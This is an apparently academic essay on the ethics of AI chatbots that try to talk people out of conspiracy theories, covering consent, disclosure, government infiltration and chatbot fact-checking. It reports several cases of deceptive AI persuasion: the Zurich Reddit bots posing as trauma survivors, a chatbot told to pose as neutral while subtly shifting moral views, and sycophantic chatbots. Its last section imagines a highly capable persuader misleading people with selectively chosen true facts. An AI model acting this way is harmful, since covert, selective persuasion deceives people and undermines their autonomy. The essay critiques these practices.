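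Some of those who resisted accused the model of human failings. They called it gullible for believing whatever someone had written down, or naive for seeing everything as "sunshine and rainbows." One participant was less willing than the model to accept official government sources as proof of openness. Some thought liberals had programmed all chatbots. Wardle and colleagues worry that such conversations could strengthen people's beliefs or put them off chatbots altogether, though they present this as a possibility, not a finding. They don't report how common the angry reactions were.

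A participant who calls the model gullible is still arguing, and has raised a fair question about how far to trust official sources. More facts from the same sources wouldn't answer it. But a participant who says they can't argue with a computer has stopped treating the model as something to reason with, which is what Strawson calls the objective attitude. To someone who feels this way, even a courteous and accurate reply may be insulting, because it suggests that no person thought them worth the time.

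Wardle and colleagues also noticed that the model often used techniques from *motivational interviewing*, a counseling method that relies on open questions, affirmation, reflective listening and summaries. The prompt hadn't asked for these techniques by name. A client who has gone to a counselor for help may welcome them, but in an argument, affirmation can sound like a tactic for managing the other person.

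A persuader may be unable to address beliefs that matter to a person's identity without giving some offense. In *Political Persuasion is Prima Facie Disrespectful*, Marshall considers beliefs that people hold largely for personal reasons, such as belonging to a group, and that they or their friends see as a sign of good judgment. Ignoring those personal reasons is insensitive, bringing them up (perhaps by suggesting that someone believes a theory in order to feel special) is uncivil, and appealing to them without saying so is manipulative. The model may have been manipulative in this way when it praised a participant for examining history critically while arguing against what that examination had led them to believe.

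Marshall thinks persuasion can be justified even if it leaves the other person with some grounds for resentment. His argument assumes that people keep their beliefs largely for personal reasons. That may be true of the participants who resisted most, but the success of evidence in these experiments suggests that it is less true of many others.

Some participants were clearly pleased. The title of the transcript analysis includes both "enlightening, smart technology" and "stupid robot," and the participant in the Miami case was amazed that the model had changed their mind. Positive reactions are some evidence that people didn't feel belittled, but weak evidence that they were treated respectfully. People can also be grateful for flattery, and in the first two bunking studies participants gave higher ratings to the model that promoted conspiracy theories. Anger is equally hard to interpret,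 because people sometimes resent losing a fair argument.

### Argument as a form of respect

Teachers and doctors also argue toward conclusions they have already reached. A doctor who explains why antibiotics won't cure a cold doesn't expect to change her own mind, and the patient has no reason to complain as long as she listens and answers his questions. People can be open to reasons without treating every question as undecided, but they do have to notice when a case is unusual, as a good doctor would if the patient turned out to have a bacterial infection. The 2024 experiments included too few true theories to show whether the model could recognize when a conspiracy theory was true.

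The doctor also has a relationship with her patient, who came to her for advice. Mitchell and Douglas think a close friend may offer opinions on a personal decision that would be inappropriate from an acquaintance. A chatbot that starts an argument uninvited has neither a friend's knowledge of the person nor a doctor's role, so whether it is being respectful depends largely on whether the person agreed to the conversation.

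Saying nothing can also be disrespectful. Galley imagines David, a professor who stops at a diner on his way to give students and colleagues a lecture on vaccine misinformation. His waitress, Rebecca, is pregnant and plans to refuse all vaccines for her child because she thinks the government has falsified the science. David has his evidence ready but says nothing to her because he considers her a lost cause. Galley thinks this is paternalistic, because David has decided on her behalf that she can't follow the argument. It would be different if he kept quiet because he was tired or short of time.

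Many people treat conspiracy theorists as David treats Rebecca, and the dialogues at least offered believers an answer. Galley would probably object to the chatbot's compliments, since he thinks strategic friendliness also shows distrust of a person's reasoning, but the dialogues would probably work about as well without them. It is less clear that David would show Rebecca respect by handing her a chatbot instructed to change her mind instead of talking to her himself. But few people have the time or knowledge to argue with every believer they meet, so the realistic alternative to the chatbot may be no answer at all.

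When someone revises a belief for good reasons, the new belief may also be more their own than the old one. A person who took a theory from a misleading video was not thinking autonomously in Beckman's sense, because misinformation and omissions had already interfered with their thinking. Accurate counterevidence can undo some of that interference. Mill thought that people who can't answer the other side's arguments have poor grounds for their own opinion. A believer who has read good answers to their reasons is in a better position, whether or not they change their mind.

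How far this defense applies depends on whether people come away with a reason for their new opinion, such as an explanation of why the flag on the moon seemed to wave. If they remember only that a chatbot disagreed, they have exchanged one authority for another. After two months, the researchers asked participants how strongly they still believed the theory, which doesn't show whether they could explain what was wrong with it.

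## Did participants agree to be persuaded, and does telling them matter?

Everyone in the debunking experiments gave informed consent, meaning they agreed to take part after the researchers described the study. But consent covers only what people have reason to expect. A patient who agrees to a blood test hasn't agreed to an operation. The participants agreed to answer a survey and talk to an AI. Whether they also agreed to have it argue against their beliefs depends on what the researchers told them.

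### What participants knew

In 2024, Costello and colleagues told participants they would be talking to an AI. They did this "to avoid deception," although earlier research suggested that people are less receptive to corrections and advice labeled as coming from an AI. An ethics committee at MIT judged the studies minimal risk and exempted them from its usual requirements.

In the supplement to *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues reproduce the message that participants read just before the conversation. It introduced "an advanced AI," gave the purpose as "to see how humans and AI can engage around complicated topics," and asked people to be open and honest and to remember that "the AI is neutral and non-judgmental." Participants in the 2024 experiments were also told that the AI was neutral. In both cases, the AI had hidden instructions to persuade participants to stop believing their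 conspiracy theory.

It was fair to call the AI "non-judgmental" but not "neutral", because its task was to change participants' minds. The stated purpose was true but vague enough to fit almost any conversation. In one of the later experiments, the researchers were franker with the control group, which discussed cats and dogs. They told this group that the purpose was to see how AI can "debate with human beings", but they didn't tell the people discussing their own conspiracy theory to expect a debate.

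Being vague is scientifically useful because it makes demand effects less likely. But this doesn't justify calling the AI neutral, because the researchers could have been vague without using that word.

People in the later experiments also enrolled without knowing that the study concerned conspiracy theories. This makes the results more informative, because believers couldn't avoid the subject by declining to enroll. But they learned the subject only after they had put time into a paid survey. They could still leave, and few did. In the second experiment, 18 of the 354 people who started the debunking dialogue never gave a second rating, and five of those had a technical fault. Evidently most people didn't mind the conversation enough to abandon paid work, but that is weaker than agreeing to it.

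Researchers can partly make up for withholding information by disclosing it in a debriefing. In the 2024 study, they told all participants about the "limitations and constraints of generative AI models." Participants may have needed that reminder, because trust in AI rose by 0.8 points on a seven-point scale after the dialogue in the small sample from the Lucid panel. But the researchers' account of the debriefing doesn't mention telling participants that the AI had been instructed to persuade them.

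Costello, Pelrine and colleagues were more open in their experiments on promoting conspiracy theories. They warned everyone in the consent form that information in the study might be inaccurate, and afterward they corrected the people they had misled. The difference makes sense if a debriefing is meant only to correct false beliefs, but less so if people are also entitled to know that someone set out to change their minds.

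*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports an experiment that involved more concealment. The chatbot was told to act as an ethics coach with a "neutral position" while trying to "subtly influence" how people rated immoral acts. It was also told not to state the direction in which it was pushing them. The debunking prompt contained no such instruction, so the model could answer honestly if a participant asked what it was trying to do.

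### The Reddit experiment

On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich secretly posted more than 1,500 AI-written comments there.

*How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) describes the method. For each post, language models wrote 16 possible replies, another model picked the best, and one of about 34 accounts posted it after a random delay. To personalize some replies, the researchers had a separate model guess the user's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their posting history. They also told the models not to prioritize ethical considerations.

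Many of the accounts invented a life story. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*, they claimed, among other things, to have survived a sexual assault, to counsel trauma victims, and to be a Black opponent of Black Lives Matter. Jaidka and Ahmed analyzed 1,532 of the comments and found that 43% claimed an identity for the writer. They also found that 46%, including some of the same comments, referred to the identity of the user or of some other group, but this category is broad, since a mention of "teenagers" was enough to count.

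The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended. They said that disclosing the AI would have made the study unfeasible, that they had checked every comment for harm, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rule against undisclosed AI. The moderators replied that they would have refused permission. They also told users, in a notice reprinted in the AI Incident Database's *META* (2025), that the university's ethics commission had approved arguments based on values, and that the researchers had switched to personalized arguments without consulting the commission.

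The commission gave the lead researcher a formal warning and promised stricter review in future, including coordination with the communities involved. It had no power to prevent publication, and the university considered the risks too small to justify suppressing the findings, but the researchers' draft paper is no longer public. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level." Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes the information scientist Casey Fiesler, who considered it "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen." Sara Gilbert, who directs research at a Cornell University lab that studies online communities, asked whether the forum can still serve its purpose if people can't trust that they are arguing with other people.

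Most of these objections don't apply to the debunking dialogues. Participants knew they were in a study and talking to an AI. They supplied their own reasons, so no model had to guess at their traits, and GPT-4 Turbo had no instructions to invent a past. Some other studies concealed the AI, but from people who had agreed to be in an experiment. Hackenburg and colleagues, for example, neither told people whether their partner was human nor asked them to guess, because most took part in several conversations and the question might have affected later ones.

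One objection to the Reddit experiment also applies to the debunking research, because in both cases the researchers decided for participants that the purpose of the conversation could stay hidden. The debunking researchers withheld far less, and nothing as serious as a false claim to have survived rape. Their participants had agreed to an experiment with an AI, but had not asked for arguments against their views. The Reddit users had asked for such arguments, but had not agreed to take part in an experiment or to argue with an AI.

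The conspiracy-dialogue researchers also had less need to hide the AI's aim than the Zurich researchers did, since the dialogues worked about as well when people knew it. On Reddit, disclosing the experiment would have been unfeasible largely because the moderators would have refused to allow it, which is a poor reason for not asking them. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had studied AI persuasion using a downloaded copy of the forum's posts, without experimenting on the forum's users.

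### Do warnings protect people?

A newer study suggests that warnings can be useful even if telling people about an AI's aim hardly weakens its effect. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Participants discussed either housing policy with GPT-4.1 or one of 15 political questions with xAI's Grok 4.5. Both models had instructions to change participants' views, usually by arguing against the position they already held.

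Before the conversation, some participants read a general warning that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, may present information selectively, and can be prompted to persuade or manipulate. In the second experiment, another group read this warning and also learned which answer the AI would argue for.

Orchinik and Rand estimate that the warnings reduced the change in people's views by 48%, with a plausible range of 37% to 60%. This figure averages the percentage reductions across topics. The average reduction was about 2 points, and people who read no warning moved by about 8.4 points, which suggests a reduction closer to a quarter. The two calculations weight the topics differently, and the 8.4 is very uncertain, so 48% may overstate the effect. Either way, people who read a warning still changed their views.

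Telling participants the AI's actual goal made little difference compared with a general warning. In the second experiment, the general warning reduced the change in belief by 3.2 points and the specific one by 3.5. Neither estimate is precise, so the specific warning could still reduce the change somewhat more or less than the general one. The warnings didn't clearly reduce people's trust in AI in general, which fell by less than a point on a 100-point scale.

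These results conflict less with *Just the Facts* than they first appear to. Announcing the AI's aim seemed to weaken the debunking dialogue only slightly, but the data are also consistent with it losing a quarter or more of its effect. The messages were also different. Orchinik and Rand warned people that the AI might give them a slanted selection of facts, which tells them what to watch for, while Costello and colleagues told people the AI's aim and then assured them that it was neutral. The subject may also matter, as Orchinik and Rand point out. Readers who suspect a slanted argument on a contested political question can usually think of good points on the other side, but this is harder when they are defending a theory that the evidence contradicts.

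Other warnings have done less. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) studied 2,800 people who had been in a dispute with someone. Each discussed the dispute with a chatbot instructed to treat their behavior as reasonable and justified. Some saw a banner above the chat saying that the chatbot was an AI. Others saw one saying that it tended to flatter users, in some cases adding that this could harm them. The labels changed what people thought of the chatbot but not how much it influenced them. This may be because people have much less motive to resist a machine that takes their side than one that contradicts them.

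People may also overlook a label. Hedrih (2026), in *Marking an informational text as AI-generated does not influence its ratings*, describes a German experiment in which labeling nutrition advice as AI-written barely affected readers' opinion of it. Only about 42% of those shown the label recalled any mention of a source.

Giving people a way to check a claim seems more promising than telling them to be careful. In a study by Liao and Sundar that McVerry describes, 477 people tried what they thought was a new health assistant, which gave them false information, such as that ginger can work better than chemotherapy against cancer. Some saw a small icon warning that the answer might be wrong. Others had a button that checked whether evidence supported the answer, and clicking it was optional for some and required for the rest. The icon alone didn't lower trust, which fell only among people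 who clicked the button. When clicking was optional, nearly half did it.

People who choose to check may already be more skeptical, so the button may not account for all of the drop in trust among them. But the difference between the icon and the button makes sense, because a warning gives readers a reason to doubt everything, while a check shows them which claims to doubt. This matters in a debunking dialogue, which may contain dozens of claims, most of them true.

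### Does disclosure make persuasion legitimate?

If manipulation is hidden influence, telling participants that the AI aims to persuade them should remove the main objection to the dialogues. The dialogues still seem to work when participants are told. This may be because people were responding to the evidence, so the effect never depended on concealment. Or disclosure may do little to protect people, who still believe a persuasive AI when they know what it is trying to do.

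A good argument may persuade people who know its purpose, but people may also be bad at resisting a misleading argument even when they know its purpose. The existing experiments can't show whether people are bad at this, because *Just the Facts* tested disclosure only with an AI that argued against conspiracy theories, mostly with good evidence, and Orchinik and Rand used political questions, where it is often unclear which side is right.

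Researchers could test this by adding disclosure to the design of the bunking experiments. Some participants would talk to an AI that makes an accurate case and others to one that makes a misleading case. Researchers would tell half of each group the AI's goal beforehand. Suppose that without disclosure both AIs move people by 12 points, roughly as in the first bunking study. The table shows three possible results of disclosure.

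| Misleading AI, with disclosure | Accurate AI, with disclosure | What this would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 11 points | Disclosure helps people judge the evidence |
| 6 points | 6 points | Disclosure makes people warier of any argument |
| 12 points | 12 points | Disclosure doesn't protect people |

The first result would be the best defense of the dialogues, because it would show that people can use the information and that accurate arguments still persuade them once they have it. The second would mean that the warning protects people from bad arguments but also keeps them from correcting their mistakes, because it weakens good and bad arguments equally. The third would be informative only if the researchers checked that participants had read and remembered the disclosure, since many people missed the label in the German study.

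A simpler test would be to show people the AI's full instructions after a debunking dialogue, ask whether they would still have agreed to the conversation, and have them rate their belief in the theory again. If their belief stayed down, the change would not depend on their not knowing the instructions. If it rose again, either they had relied on the AI seeming neutral or they resented being tricked. Their answers about consent would be useful in either case.

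Even the best result wouldn't show that disclosure is enough to make persuasion legitimate. An AI that announces its goal and then invents a document still deceives the reader, who knows to be careful but not which document is false. Jaidka and Ahmed argue for this reason that disclosure rules need to be backed by audits of how AI systems make themselves seem credible. An account labeled as a bot could still cite studies misleadingly.

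Disclosure can matter even when it has no effect on anyone's beliefs. A patient is entitled to know what a drug is for even if it works equally well without the explanation, because knowing lets them refuse it. Someone who learns that a chatbot is meant to change their mind can decline the conversation, ask for the other side's best case, or go ahead because they enjoy an argument. So the finding that disclosure makes a chatbot only slightly less persuasive is mainly a reason to disclose, and it doesn't excuse having failed to tell people.

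### From invited arguments to uninvited replies

Outside a study there is no consent form, so consent depends on how people come across the chatbot. Consent is clearest on a website that invites people to test a conspiracy theory against an AI. Visitors have asked for the argument, as the Reddit users had, and they also know that they are arguing with an AI. The operator would still have to avoid calling the AI neutral. Costello, Pennycook and Rand suggested publishing the model's prompt and clearly labeling its sources, but as a way to attract believers rather than as something believers are owed.

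They also proposed that search engines respond to conspiracy-related searches with an AI-written summary that invites the user to reply. Someone who searches for "deep state" has asked for information, not for an attempt to change their mind. Instructing the AI only to inform would fit that request better than instructing it to persuade. The user can ignore the invitation, but only if they can easily tell it apart from the ordinary results. If the summary looks like a neutral answer but is covertly meant to persuade, the user has no reason to look for the other side.

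Their most intrusive proposal is for AI-powered social media accounts that reply to people who share inaccurate conspiracy theories. They hoped the replies would benefit both the poster and anyone else reading. Clearly labeling the accounts as AI would avoid the false identities, which were the worst feature of the Zurich experiment. But in one respect the people receiving these replies would have agreed to less than the Reddit users, who had at least asked others to change their minds.

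One argument for allowing bots to correct conspiracy theories online is that a public post invites replies, and nobody needs permission to tell a stranger that the moon landing was real. But a person replies on their own time and can answer only a few posts a day. An operator with a language model could answer every post on a subject within seconds, and would have to monitor what people write to find those posts. The correction would also be public, so the poster might defend the theory to save face, whereas a survey participant could concede in private. If such bots became common, Gilbert's worry about r/changemyview would apply to many more communities, even if the bots were honestly labeled, because people who came to talk to each other would find themselves talking to machines.

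The experiments provide little evidence about whether such replies would work. Encouragingly, a single tailored message had most of the effect of a full dialogue, but it answered reasons that participants had written out at the researchers' request. A bot has much less to answer when a post only shares a video, and the person who posted it isn't being paid to read the reply.

An operator could make the bot less intrusive by having it post one short, labeled reply offering a conversation, and continue only if the person accepts. The operator could also get permission from a forum's moderators first and let users block all such replies. The bot would then reach fewer people, and probably those who least need persuading. A trial should therefore report how many people refused or blocked the bot, as well as how far the others changed their minds.

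## Who decides which beliefs should be corrected?

Before a bot can correct conspiracy theories online, someone has to decide which theories are false. That is easy for the theory that the moon landing was faked. But some theories that once sounded far-fetched were true, and a debunking bot would have had to respond to people who believed them before there was proof.

### Before the proof came out

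Under MK-Ultra, which began in 1953, the CIA gave LSD and other drugs to people who had not agreed to take them. The subjects included mental patients, prisoners and drug addicts, according to *Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule on Conspiracy Theories* (Coady, 2018). In 1973, Richard Helms, the agency's director, ordered the files destroyed, and the public learned about the program only in the following years.

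Suppose someone in 1965 had told a debunking model that the CIA was secretly drugging people. Using only what had been published by then, the model could have replied that no document confirmed the story, that many doctors would have had to keep quiet, and that mental illness was a simpler explanation for a patient's claim of being drugged. Similar arguments worked well against claims about aliens in Miami and a faked moon landing, but here they would have led the person away from the truth.

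Requiring the model to be truthful would not have prevented this, because it could have described the published evidence accurately. We also can't learn much from the few recent participants who named MK-Ultra, because today's models were trained on text about its exposure.

A good chatbot in 1970 could have told a smoker that cigarettes cause cancer and, in the same reply, that there was no evidence of a plot by tobacco companies to conceal it. The US Surgeon General had concluded in 1964, from published research, that smoking causes lung cancer, but it took much longer to prove that the companies had worked together to hide what they knew. In 1954 they had run a joint advertisement in hundreds of newspapers, promising to put people's health before their business. Internal documents that contradicted their public position leaked in 1994, and in 2006 a federal judge found that they had conspired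 to deceive the public.

Neither case means that people should have believed these theories without evidence. Someone who was certain about MK-Ultra in 1965 because of a rumor would have been right by luck. But missing evidence counts against a theory only to the extent that evidence would have come out if the theory were true. If someone starts out 50% confident in a theory, and a real conspiracy would have had a 95% chance of exposure by now, the lack of proof should lower their confidence to about 5%. If the chance of exposure was only 10%, their confidence should fall to about 47%. (This assumes that a false theory would never produce convincing proof.) A model that treats these two situations alike will talk people out of theories of the second kind without good reason.

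Nobody knows these chances precisely. In *Conspiracy Theories*, the legal scholars Sunstein and Vermeule (2009) argue that governments in open societies rarely keep their actions secret for long. Coady replies that two of their own examples, illegal wiretapping and CIA torture under George W. Bush, stayed secret for years. He adds that we know only about conspiracies that have been exposed, so the most successful ones are missing from the record. The FBI's COINTELPRO program, which tried to disrupt civil rights and antiwar groups, became public because activists burgled an FBI office and stole the files. Still, a plot that needs thousands of people to stay silent for half a century is much more likely to leak than one known to a few officials, and a model could explain that difference.

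### Suspicion in general, or case by case

Philosophers disagree about whether we can dismiss a conspiracy theory without examining its evidence. *Generalists* think conspiracy theories as a class deserve suspicion, while *particularists* think we should judge each one on its own evidence, as we would any other explanation.

Charles Pigden, a leading particularist, argues that anyone who knows some history believes many conspiracy theories, because people often conspire. Al-Qaeda's members secretly planned the attacks of September 11, 2001, so even the standard account is a conspiracy theory in the broad sense. Coady compares conspiracy theories to scientific theories. Some scientific theories, such as phrenology, were false and did great harm, but nobody proposes a cure for scientific theories in general. The publisher's description of Hagen's *Conspiracy Theories and the Failure of Intellectual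 Critique* calls case-by-case judgment the "emerging consensus" among philosophers, but not among social scientists.

Brian Keeley, whose 1999 paper started much of this debate, takes a position between the two camps. He accepts that some conspiracy theories are well founded and that no simple test can identify them. But he argues that a theory can become less believable as it ages, because its supporters have to keep adding people to the plot to explain why nobody has exposed it. Sunstein and Vermeule apply this to the claim that US officials destroyed the World Trade Center. Anyone who accepts it must think that the official commission, congressional leaders, the FBI and the media either took part or were fooled. A person who distrusts all of them has little reason to believe anything else they report.

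Neil Levy is closer to generalism. He argues that it is almost never rational to accept a conspiracy theory that contradicts the relevant experts, because people can't judge evidence at all without relying on a wider community of knowledge. His argument is convincing when many independent experts have studied a question, but weaker when the suspected conspirators control the evidence, as the CIA did in 1965.

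Pigden and Levy disagree partly about what counts as a conspiracy theory. Pigden includes any theory about a secret plot, while Levy means theories that conflict with what the relevant authorities say. So Levy can accept that al-Qaeda conspired, and Pigden can accept that most theories rejected by a wide range of independent experts are false.

Generalism gives less support than it first seems to for telling a model to reduce belief, because its general suspicion of conspiracy theories is only a starting point. Most of the theories people bring to these studies are false, so a model that always argues against them will usually be on the right side. But if someone produces a genuine leaked document, a generalist who is fairly sure the theory is false should reconsider, while a model told to reduce belief could reconsider only by disobeying its instructions. Researchers also learned how many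 of these theories are false by having a model check them one at a time, as particularists recommend.

Particularism is a reason not to give such instructions at all. M R. X. Dentith objects even to the word "debunk," because it assumes that a theory is wrong before anyone has investigated it, and recommends that people investigate theories together instead. A model could do something similar by first assessing a theory and then explaining its assessment, whether or not it supports the theory. The inform-only version of the debunking dialogue came close to this.

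Particularism is hard to practice because few people have time to investigate every theory they hear. A model that can search for evidence in seconds makes the investigation easier, but the person then has to trust the model's account of what it found.

### The proposal to infiltrate conspiracy groups

Sunstein and Vermeule proposed "cognitive infiltration," in which government officials or their allies would enter the chat rooms, social networks and meetings of groups that spread conspiracy theories and raise doubts about the theories. In one version, the officials would be open about who they were. In another, they would take part anonymously or under false identities, which Sunstein and Vermeule considered riskier but potentially more effective. They limited the proposal to theories that are false, harmful and unjustified. Sunstein joined the Obama administration the year the paper appeared,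 so critics saw the proposal as more than academic.

Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule thought ordinary rebuttals would often fail because conspiracy theories are "self-sealing," meaning that believers can treat any denial as part of the plot. They thought most believers held these theories because they had too few sources of information, which they called a "crippled epistemology," and not because they were mentally ill or irrational.

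Coady objects that under Sunstein and Vermeule's infiltration plan, officials would be conspiring to convince people that officials don't conspire. If open societies expose secrets as quickly as Sunstein and Vermeule believe, they would expose the infiltration too, giving people a new reason to distrust the government. Sunstein and Vermeule recognized this danger but thought exposure could also have a benefit, because members of the infiltrated groups would begin to suspect one another. Coady considers the plan manipulation of public opinion and thinks it would probably break US rules against covert propaganda.

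The proposal also assumes a "well-motivated government" that acts only when doing so improves social welfare. Sunstein and Vermeule call this a standard assumption in policy analysis, but here it assumes away most of the problem of who should decide which beliefs to correct. People value a free press partly because governments sometimes have bad motives, especially when they act in secret. In the 1960s, for example, the CIA was drugging people, and the officials best placed to confirm it were the ones doing it.

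Hagen argues in *Is Infiltration of "Extremist Groups" Justified?* (2010) that the proposal conflicts with the values of an open society and is "epistemically indefensible." His *Conspiracy Theories and Stylized Facts* (2011) adds that the proposal relies on a caricature of people who doubt official accounts. In a review of a book by David Ray Griffin, Hagen asks whether it is wise to let government agents decide which accounts of history to undermine. He also says he tends to agree with Griffin, who rejects the official account of September 11. The evidence is strongly against them on that, but Hagen's question is still a good one. His example also shows that someone can examine the evidence about a theory at length and still judge it badly.

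The debunking dialogues resemble cognitive infiltration. In both, someone settles the conclusion in advance and sends a persuader to raise doubts. The compliments in the dialogues also fit research that Sunstein and Vermeule cite in a footnote, suggesting that a persuader should begin by affirming a person's other beliefs, competence or character.

But researchers, not a government, ran the dialogues, and the participants knew they were talking to an AI in a study. The results also weaken the case for infiltration. Sunstein and Vermeule seem to have been right that many believers lack information, which is close to Costello's explanation. But they wrote in an earlier version of their paper (2008) that conspiracy theorists were unlikely to be persuaded by attempts to dispel their theories. The dialogues persuaded many of them with evidence presented openly, so there is less reason to send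 agents under false names. A government's chatbot might do worse, since many of these theories are about the government.

Language models also greatly reduce the number of people needed for infiltration. In 2009 a government would have needed many agents who knew each theory well, whereas the Zurich researchers could leave the arguing on Reddit to language models. A government could also skip infiltration and pressure the companies whose chatbots people already consult. Sunstein and Vermeule noted that independent experts are more credible than officials, but only if the government does not appear to control them. The same is probably true of chatbots, so a government that influenced one would have a motive to hide it.

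### What chatbots tell people now

Most people who ask chatbots about conspiracy theories do so outside experiments. In *Just Asking Questions*, FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues (2026) posed as casually curious users and asked seven chatbots about nine theories in late 2024. The chatbots usually answered with facts. Perplexity most consistently gave facts and directed people to reliable sources, while Google's Gemini often declined to discuss politics. Grok's "Fun Mode", which xAI removed that December, joked about whether Trump had rigged the 2024 election and recommended websites that promote theories about September 11.

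The chatbots pushed back most on racist theories and least on theories about the Kennedy assassination. FitzGerald and colleagues suspect that companies concentrate on the answers that would cause the worst scandals. The researchers would prefer chatbots to recognize conspiracist ways of asking questions and respond firmly whatever the topic. This generalist policy could treat questions about real conspiracies, such as MK-Ultra, like questions about unfounded ones. "Why did the CIA drug people?" has the same form as "Why did the CIA kill JFK?", one of the questions they used, but only the first describes something known to have happened.

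They also counted it as a problem when a chatbot was noncommittal or presented conspiracy theories on equal terms with official findings. That makes sense for September 11, but it is less clearly a fault for the Kennedy assassination, since FitzGerald and colleagues accept that some questions about it remain open. Government reports counted as verified sources, which is usually reasonable but would have been a mistake for MK-Ultra.

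The 2026 test by NPR and NewsGuard used newer chatbots and 15 false stories. The testers asked about each story once neutrally and once as if it were true, and six chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time. In one of the failures Huo describes, Meta AI repeated a false report about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France and didn't say until the sixth paragraph of its answer that it had found no official confirmation. NewsGuard had already investigated every story, so the test shows how often chatbots agree with human investigators, but not how they treat a suspicion nobody has been able to check.

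Other tests are less encouraging. Eleven leading chatbots repeated false claims in the news more than 28% of the time in January 2026, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a study by Forum AI in which four chatbots made factual errors in nearly 36% of their answers about elections. These figures measure different things. An answer with one error can still reach the right conclusion, and NewsGuard has used some prompts that imitate people trying to get around a chatbot's safeguards.

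Companies also have to decide whether their chatbots should refuse some questions. Refusing avoids misleading people, but it also leaves false beliefs uncorrected. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that most chatbots declined many news questions in 2024. A year later they answered every question NewsGuard asked, and the share of responses containing false information had risen from 18% to 35%.

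### Asking Grok

On the social media platform X, anyone can reply to a post and ask Grok whether it is true, and the answer usually appears publicly within seconds. People who do this have at least asked for an assessment, unlike someone corrected by an uninvited bot, though some only want to mock the post's author.

*Fact-check?* (2026) summarizes research that counted more than 1.5 million English-language requests for Grok or Perplexity to check claims on X between February and September 2025. People who asked Grok leaned Republican, and those who asked Perplexity leaned Democratic. Three professional fact-checkers also rated 188 posts. Grok-3's verdict matched a fact-checker's 57.9% of the time, almost as often as the fact-checkers agreed with one another (59.3%). The professionals often disagreed, but a user who reads one confident verdict from Grok can't see that.

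*Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) analyzes 169,137 posts that called on Grok, mostly to get or verify information. About 77% of the users did so only once. The paper also compares Grok with Community Notes, X's volunteer fact-checking system, and finds that people usually turned to Grok earlier. A note appears publicly only if volunteers who tend to disagree with each other rate it as helpful. Grok's answers don't need this approval, which makes them faster but gives Grok's developer much more control over what people read.

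### A few companies, many users

That control became obvious in May 2025, when Grok started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the system prompt. Users noticed because the answers were so out of place, but they might have missed a subtler change.

Governments can influence chatbots too. NewsGuard found that five Chinese chatbots failed to correct false pro-China claims 60% of the time in English, either repeating the claim or giving no real answer. Ten Western AI tools debunked the two claims NewsGuard tested on them. Language also matters. In the audit that imitated malicious users, chatbots repeated pro-China falsehoods 24% of the time in English and 33% in Mandarin. A government that controls what people publish in a language can influence what models learn from text in that language, even if it has no power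 over the companies that build them.

Concentration would matter even if chatbots were very accurate. Suppose 1,000 people each ask a different adviser the same question, and each adviser has an independent 10% chance of being wrong. About 100 people will get a wrong answer, and the other 900 can correct them. If all 1,000 ask one chatbot with the same error rate, there is a 10% chance that they all get a wrong answer. The average number of wrong answers is the same, but when the single chatbot is wrong, there may be nobody left to notice. Having several chatbots helps, but less than having independent advisers, because chatbots learn from much of the same text. The partisan difference between Grok's and Perplexity's users suggests that some people may choose the chatbot they expect to agree with them.

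However, few people have an independent expert to ask. Most would otherwise use a search engine, and the chatbots in the NPR test did better than search engines. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy researcher, told NPR about cases where the only rebuttal of a conspiracy theory was in Turkish, and a chatbot found and summarized it for him. A chatbot in 1965 might have been wrong about MK-Ultra, but a newspaper or an encyclopedia from that year would have been no better, so that possibility is a poor reason to give up this kind of help.

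Conflicts of interest are a more serious concern. If the tobacco companies had owned the most popular source of answers in 1960, they could have secretly instructed it to reassure smokers. The companies that make chatbots also have secrets and commercial interests, and people will ask the chatbots about those companies.

Companies could reduce this risk without giving up the benefits. They could instruct models to assess theories rather than reduce belief in them, publish their system prompts with a record of every change, and let outsiders test how the models answer questions about the companies themselves. Outside testing can work quickly. After NPR shared its findings, Microsoft's search engine stopped producing AI summaries for the questions it had failed. But testers can catch only the errors they already know about. When a suspicion is still unproven, a chatbot should say what evidence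 exists and how likely more would be to have come out by now if the suspicion were true.

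## What would follow if the persuader were far more capable?

People can catch a chatbot's errors only if they have information it lacks or can at least follow its reasoning. A professional fact-checker could check GPT-4 Turbo's claims. A much more capable model might make arguments that hardly anyone could check, and might persuade nearly everyone it talked to. Even if the 2024 dialogues were acceptable, the reasons for accepting them might not apply to this model's dialogues.

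### Which defenses would survive?

Defenders of the current dialogues can say that the model made accurate claims that addressed each participant's own reasons, that participants could reply and check the claims, and that most kept their belief anyway.

A far more capable persuader would probably still be accurate, since it should make fewer mistakes. But it would also have more true facts to choose from. Suppose there are 20 independent facts about a theory, ten for it and ten against, and each should double or halve the odds that the theory is true. Someone who starts at even odds and hears all 20 should end up back at even odds. If they hear only three of the facts against the theory, they will put the odds at 8 to 1 against it (2 × 2 × 2). If they hear all ten, and none of the facts in favor, they will put the odds at 1,024 to 1 against. Every statement is true in both cases, but the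 persuader that knows more can mislead people further. People could allow for the facts they haven't heard, but only if they have some idea how many there are.

A more capable model should also be better at answering people's reasons for their beliefs. It might find the one misunderstanding a belief depends on and clear it up in two sentences, where GPT-4 Turbo needed several screens of text. That would be a benefit, but the same skill would help it find the true statement that a person is least able to resist, which may not be the one that best answers their reasons.

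People could still reply, but replying would protect them less, just as a beginner can make any legal move against a strong chess program and still lose. Replying protects people because a good objection can expose a bad argument. If a persuader can find a convincing answer to every objection, including the correct ones, a person who fails to refute its argument learns nothing about whether the argument is right.

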